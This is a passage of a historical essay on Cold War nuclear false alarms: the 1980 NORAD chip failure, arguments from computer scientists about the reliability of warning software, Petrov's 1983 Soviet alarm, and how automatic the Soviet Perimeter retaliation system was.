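Warning displays showed false missiles again on 28 May 1980, for six seconds. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 of them and the alternate Pentagon centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began to investigate. The error returned six days later and lasted much longer. The times below come from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and from Hart and Goldwater.

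| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June 1980 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m. in Washington) | The Strategic Air Command's screens show 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | The command orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screens show 2,020 missiles, attributed to the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
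| Shortly after | The Pentagon's screens show 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that the error was recognizable because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The Strategic Air Command had also telephoned NORAD at the start and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Its crews started their engines anyway, because standing procedure called for this on any indication of attack. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the doomsday plane taxied into position but did not take off. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off after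 NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Some accounts describe a much shorter alarm. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each of the June alarms lasted about three minutes. Brown's minute-by-minute report shows that the whole event lasted longer, though officers may have needed only about three minutes to conclude that the data were false.

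NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration, hoping to catch the fault, and installed a program to intercept it. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault recurred and the program missed it. The Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. The alert lasted seventeen minutes. Brzezinski learned from *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House document written that day, that officers had resolved the alert without a threat assessment conference.

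Investigators traced all three alarms to a 46-cent chip in the machine that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. The chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros in the filler messages with 2s, so "000" became "002" or "200". NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed clear, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. The diagnosis remained uncertain, as Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

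The June alarms worried Brown more than the one in November, which he could attribute to a test. He wrote that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He was still sure that nobody would launch an attack on false data, but he worried that officers who had seen so many false alarms might ignore a real one.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a member of Carter's National Security Council staff who later ran the CIA. He wrote in his memoirs that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before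 Brzezinski meant to call Carter and recommend retaliation, Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, as does Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Kimball (2019) tells the story in nearly the same words but dates the call to 3 June 1980.

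Documents from the time point to June. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the National Security Archive has since published Odom's remark about the Pentagon's conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The Strategic Air Command's bombers reacted in June but, if Brown was right, not in November. The false totals on the command's screens, 200 and 2,020, also add up to roughly Gates's 2,200. The main evidence for November is Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so one of them may have merged two alarms. Odom had also taken a four o'clock call about a single missile in October 1979, which could have added to the confusion.

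No document from the time records a call to Brzezinski during either the November 1979 or the June 1980 alarm. In his memorandum to Carter after the June alarm, Brzezinski (1980), *Missile Warning Incident*, he answered the president's technical questions but did not mention being woken. Officials told the *New York Times* that the November alarm had not been urgent enough to notify anyone senior. The National Security Archive suspected them of hiding the call to Brzezinski, but if the call came in June, the officials may have been telling the truth.

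### The Hart–Goldwater inquiry

The public learned of the alarms through leaks. On 7 June 1980, the day after the last alarm, Brown proposed to Carter that they be "brutally honest internally" and fix the faults "with a minimum of publicity". Odom wanted an outside commission, partly for political reasons. He argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command could not be left to investigate themselves, and that a review run by Brown would not convince critics. On 20 June the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and they published an unclassified report in October.

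Officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, or about seven a day. They held one when a sensor picked up something that was not a threatening launch, or when someone moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Many natural events give off heat that resembles a missile's exhaust, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect some of those events. The plaintiff in *Johnson v. Weinberger*, a lawsuit against launch on warning, later relied on such figures, but 3,703 is not a count of false alarms.

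Another 147 conferences, about one every four days, dealt with detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference. The first, which had alarmed Odom, came on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. The others came from the November test data, a Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980 in which one of four missiles briefly seemed able to reach North America, and the chip failure on 3 June. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, adds 6 June as a fifth, but the White House memorandum written that day supports the senators' count of four.

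NORAD officials guessed that computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of these errors before June 1980.

NORAD made several repairs:

- It changed the filler messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports, and added a check for errors introduced in transmission.
- It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, with an alarm for any message that contained missile numbers.
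- It opened permanent voice lines between the command posts, so that officers could quickly identify a false display.
- It built a separate site for testing software, which began work in September 1980.

The Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The GAO later put the cost of the repairs at more than $16 million.

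Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors before anyone did anything irrevocable. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible if the GAO meant steps such as sending up bombers. Still, the senators were troubled by "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the error. They asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that arrived amid stray data.

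Some blamed the failures on purchasing rules that treated warning computers like those used for payroll. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 but did not come into operation until 1979. The GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the failures. It attributed the system's wider troubles to scattered management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD. Replacement was slow, and the GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation.

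### How likely are two sensors to be wrong together?

Supporters of launch on warning proposed to guard against false alarms by waiting until two different kinds of sensor agreed. In the early 1970s, the McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of a false alarm from any single warning system "negligible", and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal". The figures behind Lynn's 1969 talking points, which the National Security Archive has published, make the claim about single systems hard to believe. Half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon radars were false, and even the new warning satellite, then still in development, might give one false alarm a year. Lynn was arguing for a position, but he was drawing on classified information about systems in use.

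The second claim rests on multiplying probabilities. If each of two sensors is wrong on one day in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days. But the errors may not be independent, because two sensors may share a computer, a power supply or a programmer's mistaken assumption, and a single fault can then produce both false reports.

No sensor reported an attack in November 1979 or June 1980, so the alarms do not refute what McDonnell Douglas said about sensors. They show that false reports can arise later in the warning system. On 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screens first showed missiles from submarines and then, six minutes into the alarm, 2,020 missiles attributed to radar. One chip had produced all of these reports, but a computer reading only NORAD's messages could have taken them as growing evidence from different sources.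 A computer connected directly to the satellites would have found no evidence of an attack.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a second sensor helps. Suppose the first sensor gives one false alarm a year, a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and both sensors would detect a real attack. In 1,000 years, the first sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm from it alone is real about 0.1 per cent of the time.

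If the second sensor confirms one in every 1,000 false alarms, the same 1,000 years will include one confirmed false alarm and one real attack, so a confirmed alarm is real about half the time. If shared faults make the sensor confirm one in every 100, there will be ten confirmed false alarms for every real attack. Under either assumption, a computer that fires on every confirmed alarm would run the following risks.

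| How often the second sensor wrongly agrees | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real | Chance of at least one false launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 − 0.999³⁰, about 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 − 0.99³⁰, about 26% |

The result depends heavily on how often a second sensor wrongly confirms a false alarm, and that rate is very hard to measure. Suppose, generously, that this never happened in the 147 conferences on possible threats. If the true rate were one in 100, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of seeing no cases (0.99¹⁴⁷). Distinguishing a rate of one in 100 from one in 1,000 with any confidence would take at least several hundred such conferences, with the sensors, computers and software unchanged throughout.

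A real missile launch is not always an attack. The Soviet Union launched missiles during an exercise on 15 March 1980, and officers needed time to establish that they were not aimed at North America. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the direct sensor data would have shown real missiles while NORAD's messages showed hundreds. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, criticises official optimism on these grounds, arguing that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led officers to launch the bombers or do worse.

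### What the computer scientists concluded

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) agreed with the senators that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. People had time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and procedure required confirmation from a separate system. He thought simultaneous false alerts were very unlikely "under normal circumstances", but most of his argument concerns abnormal ones.

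Borning thought part of the danger was that each side's forces reacted to the other's. Because one chip failed, about a hundred B-52 crews started their engines, missile crews went on higher alert and a command plane took off and flew over the Pacific. Soviet observers could have seen some of this and raised their own alert, which the Americans would have seen in turn. Pentagon officials detected no Soviet response in June 1980, but when reporters asked about such a chain reaction, one official replied, "I'm going to duck that question". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda, while Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet worry reasonable and was disturbed by American "complacency".

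Unrelated errors can also look like a pattern. Borning recounts the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Russian fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear strike.

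Borning's other main point is that a computer can work exactly as its designers intended and still be wrong if they failed to foresee something. On 5 October 1960, a new BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD's system calculated with 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way. No part had broken, but nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave. Borning adds that computers typically give no sign that they have reached the limits of their design, whereas a person may notice that something is odd.

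Borning also pointed out that nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet systems while both were on high alert, when a launch decision would be most likely. He could not establish whether Soviet warning computers had made similar mistakes. They had done so in 1983, but the Soviet government kept the incident secret.

Two years earlier, David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had made the most thorough version of the argument about testing. He was writing about a different weapon, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed shield against Soviet missiles. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on the project's computing and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

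Parnas began by contrasting software with most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons, engineers can be confident that it will hold fifteen, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. But changing one digit of a program's input can send it down a path that nobody has tried, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all. Even if a program were small enough to prove correct, the proof would show only that it does what its specification requires, and nobody could write a reliable specification without knowing what weapons, decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would use.

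Parnas argued that, in practice, people come to trust large programs by using them and correcting the errors they find. A missile shield would first be tested realistically in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct its errors. The shield might work, but nobody would have good reason to believe so beforehand.

An automatic launch system would need much simpler software than a missile shield because it would not have to track and shoot down thousands of objects. It would also get some realistic testing, since every ordinary day tests whether it stays quiet when there is no attack. The 3,703 routine conferences are a record of such tests. But peacetime operation is weak evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis, when both sides' forces would be moving and some sensors might be destroyed. A designer would have to specify in advance how it should handle such situations.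 Parnas's argument is therefore weaker for false alarms on a quiet day than for false alarms in a crisis.

Defenders of the warning system replied that people had caught every error. Bartholomew told the secretary of state that the computer worked only as a "burglar alarm" and had no direct part in a decision to retaliate. Brown told Carter that there would be more false alarms but "no chance" of irretrievable action. The record partly supports them, since several alarms in quick succession had led to nothing worse than crews starting engines and a few aircraft taking off. But this is a defence of human judgment, so it counts against automating the launch. It also rests on a small number of cases. None occurred during a crisis like that of 1962, and in every case officers could find sensors that contradicted the screens.

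A second reply is that societies already trust safety systems they cannot fully test. Engineers do not cause a meltdown to test a reactor's emergency cooling, for example. In the missile-shield debate, the panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport group, argued at the end of 1985 that designers could build the system from loosely connected parts and test each part separately. That is a fair answer to the claim that software must be perfect to be useful, but it is a weaker defense of automatic launch. When a reactor's protection system is in doubt, it can shut the reactor down, and a needless shutdown costs only money. Its designers can therefore accept many false alarms to miss very few real emergencies. A launch computer has a comparable safe choice only if its country can hold fire and still retaliate later, and such a country has little need for the computer.

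## Soviet quick launch, the 1983 false alarm and the Perimeter system

Unlike American officials, Soviet officials left very few written records about launch on warning, and most of what historians know about Soviet launch plans comes from memoirs and from interviews that retired officers gave once the Cold War was ending. The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to fire before American warheads landed, and about whether it built a machine that could order a launch without a human decision.

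### Kosygin's ban and Semenov's empty silos

Former Soviet officials said at a 1994 conference that Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier from 1964 to 1980, "very categorically prohibited to even discuss" launching on warning (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Their account relies on memory and does not include a date for the ban.

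A Soviet diplomat nevertheless raised the idea with the Americans, according to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (ACDA, 1973), an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On 27 April 1970, at the first round of strategic arms talks, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov argued for a ban on producing missiles with several warheads. The Americans said such missiles strengthened deterrence. Semenov replied that they talked as if missiles in fixed silos were the only weapons either side had. He added that, because of early warning systems, an attacker might find the silos empty, as the missiles might "already be in flight".

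Gerard Smith answered for the United States on 12 May. He asked whether Semenov was suggesting that a government should launch its missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from its warning system. He said the United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack so that it would not have to do this.

General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, advised Semenov not to reply at once. He later complained privately to his American counterpart, General Royal Allison, that a military man should know the answer. When Allison said he did not, Ogarkov claimed the Soviets had been applying doctrine from American manuals. At the next meeting, Semenov said his remark had nothing to do with accidental launches and that the American defence secretary had spoken of considering launch on warning. Smith corrected him, quoted the secretary's rejection of the idea and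 said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him but offered no such statement, and a colleague later told the Americans that the Soviet side considered the question closed.

Semenov's remark is weak evidence of Soviet war plans, because he probably did not know them. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told the 1994 conference that no Soviet diplomat knew the country's military doctrine. "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources," he said (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). Ogarkov would have known the plans, but he preferred not to discuss them. The Soviet Union also had no missile-warning complex in service when Semenov spoke. The first, a pair of radars near Murmansk and Riga with a command post outside Moscow, entered service four months later, in August 1970 (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's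 NC3 and Early Warning Systems*).

### The "retaliatory-meeting strike"

The clearest description of a Soviet quick-launch posture comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. He spoke to John Hines, an American researcher working for a Pentagon contractor, in Moscow in December 1992. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains a summary of the conversation based on notes.

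Korobushin said that his service had feared an American first strike and so had built a system that could launch "as soon as launches were detected". The Russian name for this was *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, or retaliatory-meeting strike, because the Soviet missiles would launch while the American ones were still in flight. His figures are enough to reconstruct the timetable below. The last three rows assume that the leaders deliberate for ten minutes, starting when the radars confirm the attack.

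| Time before the first American warhead lands | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Satellites detect the launches |
| About 14 minutes | Radars confirm where the missiles are heading, and the attack counts as confirmed |
| About 4 minutes | The leaders decide to launch |
| 3 minutes 47 seconds | The order reaches every launch site, 13 seconds after leaving Moscow |
| 2 minutes 47 seconds | The missiles leave their silos, after 60 seconds of preparation |

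Korobushin thought this "more than enough time", but it looks rather tight. General Andrian Danilevich, who spent twenty-six years on the General Staff and directed the writing of its main work on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that before there were satellites, the radar near Riga gave only five or ten minutes' warning. If radar confirmation came ten minutes before impact instead of fourteen, leaders who took ten minutes to decide would be too late to save their missiles.

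The timetable also assumes an attack by missiles based in the United States. Missiles fired from nearby submarines would arrive much sooner, as would the Pershing II missiles that NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on strategic arms for the Communist Party's Central Committee and joined in Korobushin's interview, believed the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty overnight. If Kataev was right about the target, the leaders might have been killed before the end of the ten minutes that Korobushin's plan gave them to deliberate.

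The Russian term is ambiguous, like the American phrase "launch under attack". Some Soviet officials used it to mean launching before any warhead had landed, while others meant launching after the first explosions but before the rest of the attack arrived. A false alarm could trigger a launch only under the first meaning, so the dispute over Soviet policy depends largely on which meaning the General Staff intended.

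### Launch on warning or retaliation after ride-out?

Blair, the former Minuteman officer, came to believe that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning by the 1980s, much as it had to American planning. Pavel Podvig, who has studied Soviet nuclear forces for decades, disagrees. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), he argues that the Soviet Union relied on absorbing an attack and then striking back.

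Podvig traces this choice to a quarrel in the late 1960s between rival missile designers, known as the "small civil war". Their designs suited different strategies, so the government set up a commission to choose a strategy. By his account, the commission rejected launch on warning in favour of a "deep second strike", delivered after riding out the attack. American missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. Waiting was also safer because Soviet radars stood on Soviet soil and detected missiles late, whereas the United States had warning radars far forward of its own territory. When satellites came, they could confirm an attack independently but added little time for a decision.

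In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to what Podvig calls launch from under attack, a strike ordered after sensors have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory but while the attack continues. He writes that Soviet leaders did not face "use them or lose them" pressure, because it was enough for a fraction of their weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy eighty targets in the United States.

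The designers' quarrel came to a head in July 1969, when Brezhnev gathered fifty or sixty ministers, generals and engineers near Yalta. Igor Illarionov, who took notes there as an aide to the future defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, described the meeting for Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. One designer offered a missile with six warheads and a weakly protected silo, the other a missile with four warheads that was much more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the disagreement was really about doctrine, and that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter the Americans. Brezhnev, unwilling to quarrel with his friends, approved both missiles. Illarionov agreed with Podvig that the supporters of survivable missiles won the argument over doctrine, but he said the doctrine formally adopted as a result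 was the retaliatory-meeting strike.

Viktor Surikov, a deputy director of the leading Soviet missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. The reason he gave was that knowledgeable people did not believe the missiles and their control system could survive an attack and still respond.

Both sides of the argument cite Soviet spending. Korobushin asked why the country would have paid billions of roubles for such a fast control system if it had not meant to use the speed. Podvig points to the massive programme of the early 1980s that hardened missiles so that they could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. A force that expected to launch before the first impact would hardly need this, except as insurance. Hines concluded that Soviet commanders could launch on warning by the mid-1970s,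 and that they prepared to strike first, to launch on warning and to retaliate.

That conclusion fits most of the testimony, and Podvig does not deny that the equipment would have allowed a true launch on warning. Korobushin, who built control systems, described what they could do, while Podvig describes the procedure for using them. The same gap between capability and intent appears in the American record. Podvig's account of the intent is more convincing because it explains both the fast control system and the hardened missiles, but it depends heavily on a few well-placed informants. Danilevich gave it some independent support when he said that firing within minutes of a sensor report "was considered to be problematic because of false warnings caused by flocks of geese", and that the Soviet Union therefore involved several people in the decision.

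Russia's declared policy later moved closer to launch on warning. Since 2020, its official doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig reads this partly as an attempt to keep attackers uncertain, and he expects the underlying procedure to have changed little.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, entered service in December 1982 after about ten years of development. Nine months later it reported an American attack. US-Soviet relations were exceptionally tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner at the start of the month and NATO was about to deploy the Pershings.

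Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. In Podvig's reconstruction, a computer first reported that a satellite had detected a missile rising from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to raise the warning to "missile attack". The system passed the alarm to the next level of command without waiting for approval from Serpukhov-15. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault, but the operators watching a live picture from the satellite's sensors could see no missiles. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

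He later gave several reasons for this judgement. He did not expect a surprise attack, even in a tense autumn, and he thought that if the Americans did attack, they would begin with more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions. As with the Greenland moonrise of 1960, the designers had not anticipated what the sensors would detect.

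A designer could have programmed a computer with one of Petrov's reasons by telling it to ignore any attack of fewer than a hundred missiles. The computer would then have ignored the false alarm that night, but not the one in June 1980, when a faulty American chip generated a false warning of 2,020 missiles. Petrov's other reasons came from his knowledge of world politics and of his own equipment, which would have been harder to write down in advance.

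The designers of the Soviet warning system had less faith in operators. According to Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer, they had planned to give Oko a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that a person could help evaluate what the satellites saw, but they later removed it. They presumably did so after the 1983 false alarm, since Petrov's crew still had a picture to check. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and repeatedly tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. An operator may still report separately that an alarm looks wrong and argue for blocking it, roughly as Petrov did, but without the picture he had.

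### Could a launch have followed?

Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig tests this claim by tracing the steps that would have had to follow the alarm for it to lead to war.

An alarm from Serpukhov-15 went to the headquarters of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. The duty officer there would have set up a conference call, probably among the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Unlike an American president, the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the participants agreed that the threat was serious, they could send a "preliminary command", which put the system into working condition but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then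 wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire. They might have decided not to after a single explosion that looked like an accident.

The 1983 alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, followed closely by Petrov's assessment, so he was not the only person between the computer and the leadership. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone higher up was ready to believe the alarm or considered acting on it. Even if they had acted, the procedure would have allowed them only to send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, which would not have come because the alarm was false. Podvig concludes that Petrov helped his superiors reach the right answer, that they would probably have reached it anyway, and that popular accounts exaggerate the danger.

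Korobushin's account offers similar reassurance without relying on Podvig's view that the Soviet Union waited for explosions. By his timetable, an attack counted as confirmed only when radars had detected the missiles, and on 26 September the radars would have detected nothing. Under either account, leaders would have had to ignore their own procedure to launch. They might have done so, since frightened people do break rules, but a launch would have required much more than one officer's decision.

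Alarms that began with radars were potentially more dangerous, and Podvig describes two. On 13 January 1978, a Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran its combat computer on training data to show off the system, without telling his superiors. The data simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a radar unit processed a recorded track of an American missile, kept for calibration, as if it were live. Neither alarm led anyone to start the launch procedure.

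Soviet officers seem to have coped partly because they distrusted their machines. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig lists this distrust of the equipment among the factors that reduced the danger of war. Relying on it is uncomfortable, because better equipment would weaken the safeguard.

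Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because Soviet documents on such incidents are, he writes, "virtually nonexistent". He believes the most serious cases are known. His analysis concerns peacetime alarms. In a crisis, the General Staff might already have raised its forces' readiness, and the leaders might already have sent the preliminary command.

### How Perimeter works

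A country can safely wait for explosions before retaliating only if someone can still give the order afterward. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that by the late 1970s Soviet leaders had begun to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond.

They had reason to worry about their communications as well as their lives. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had led the rocket forces' science committee, told Hines that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He had calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10 per cent.

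Perimeter was one answer to this problem. Accounts by Podvig, Kataev and Korobushin agree on most of the sequence.

1. **Activation.** In peacetime the system cannot order a launch. If the leaders believe that an attack may be under way, they send the preliminary command, which also authorises a reserve command post to order retaliation under certain conditions.
2. **Explosions.** Sensors look for signs that nuclear weapons have gone off on Soviet territory: a flash of light, a seismic shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
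3. **Silence from Moscow.** The reserve post establishes that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
4. **The order.** If all the conditions hold, the reserve post issues the launch order. Witnesses disagree about whether an officer there has to decide on it.
5. **Command rockets.** Special rockets lift off from well-hidden silos. Korobushin said that these silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the protection of ordinary Soviet missile silos.
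6. **Launch.** As they fly, the rockets radio launch codes directly to the surviving missiles, bypassing every headquarters in between.

The United States also had command rockets. In its Emergency Rocket Communications System, Minuteman missiles carried radio transmitters, but a person had to push a button to launch them.

The date Perimeter entered service is uncertain. Kataev said that design work began in the mid-1960s and that the command rockets were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". According to Ryabikhin, the Russian defence ministry's website gives 1986. These dates may refer to different stages of the system. Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed report that the central component uses artificial intelligence software, but warns that most public information about Perimeter is rumour.

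### How automatic was it?

Korobushin and Kataev used the name "Dead Hand", which suggests a machine that fires after everyone is dead. The men who worked on Soviet command and control disagreed about whether such a machine existed.

| Witness | His connection with the system | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | The automatic trigger was in place but switched off, to be activated only in a crisis; nobody would then need to push a button |
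| Danilevich, December 1992 | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The command rockets existed, but the automatic version was "very dangerous" and went no further than an idea |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Adviser on strategic arms at the Central Committee | The command rockets could fly on an order from the centre or, once the leaders had released control, on a signal from the sensors |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger | Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the trigger, and nobody built it |
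| Valery Yarynich, in later writings and interviews | Retired colonel who had worked on missile command and control | Officers in a protected bunker kept the final decision |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. Surikov said that Akhromeev had turned down the automatic trigger on the recommendation of Korobushin, a trusted adviser. If that is true, Korobushin told an American that the system was in place even though he had helped to stop it.

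Korobushin may have had a motive for claiming that the missiles would launch whatever happened. Hines recalls that Korobushin revealed the Dead Hand "somewhat spontaneously and with anger" just after hearing a question about President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting. He was explaining why an American plan to destroy the Soviet leadership "would have been futile", and the claim supported that argument. But Kataev confirmed the automatic trigger six months later and in more detail, although he had sat in on Korobushin's interview and so was not an entirely independent witness.

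Danilevich's account is also inconsistent, though his interview was transcribed from a tape and is therefore a better record than the notes from the others. He first said that once seismic readings had shown a massive hit, a rocket would fly and give the signal for the "automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons", which sounds like a launch triggered by sensors. Minutes later he said that the Soviet Union had rejected the automatic version because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Perhaps he first meant that a person received the sensor readings and only the transmission of the orders was automatic.

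Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Danilevich or Korobushin would know more about nuclear doctrine. Kirshin chose Danilevich, because the services took no part in the General Staff's most sensitive planning. But he acknowledged that Korobushin had great technical knowledge, which matters here because whether engineers had installed a trigger is a technical question.

Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets. Hines also concluded that engineers at least designed the automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype, but found it unclear whether the trigger ever went into service. Burr and Savranskaya also leave that question open, and note that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga believed the automatic feature had become operational.

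Podvig has since cited Soviet documents suggesting that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that the leaders could switch on during a "threatening period", after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and according to Podvig the system never operated in that mode. This agrees with the accounts of Danilevich and Surikov, and documents from the time deserve more weight than recollections. Korobushin and Kataev may have described a design they knew well as if it were the system in service. On present evidence, Perimeter probably kept a person in the decision.

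Podvig, who takes several of Perimeter's conditions from a 2003 book by Yarynich, says that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post have to decide. If their orders are to launch whenever the three conditions hold, they are following a rule and might add little that a machine would not. If they can weigh the situation and refuse, Perimeter is better described as a form of predelegation that, unlike the American kind, begins only in a crisis.

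### Did it make Soviet leaders less likely to fire?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint. If the warning system reports an attack but the evidence is unclear, a general secretary who expects to be dead in ten minutes, with no one left to retaliate, has a strong reason to launch at once. If he trusts Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. The reserve post will retaliate without him if the attack is real, but if the alarm is false, there will be no explosions and no missiles will be launched.

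This reasoning addresses Blair's worry that leaders might fire early for fear of losing command of their forces. It is also consistent with Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, in which leaders would normally wait for explosions before launching. Danilevich thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage, so a leader could lose most of the missiles and still retaliate if he could command some of the rest.

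Perimeter could also launch by mistake once someone has switched it on, which could outweigh this benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader in a grave crisis has a 5 per cent chance of firing on a false alarm without Perimeter, but only a 1 per cent chance if they trust it. Perimeter then lowers the total danger only if its own chance of a mistaken launch during that crisis is below about 4 per cent.

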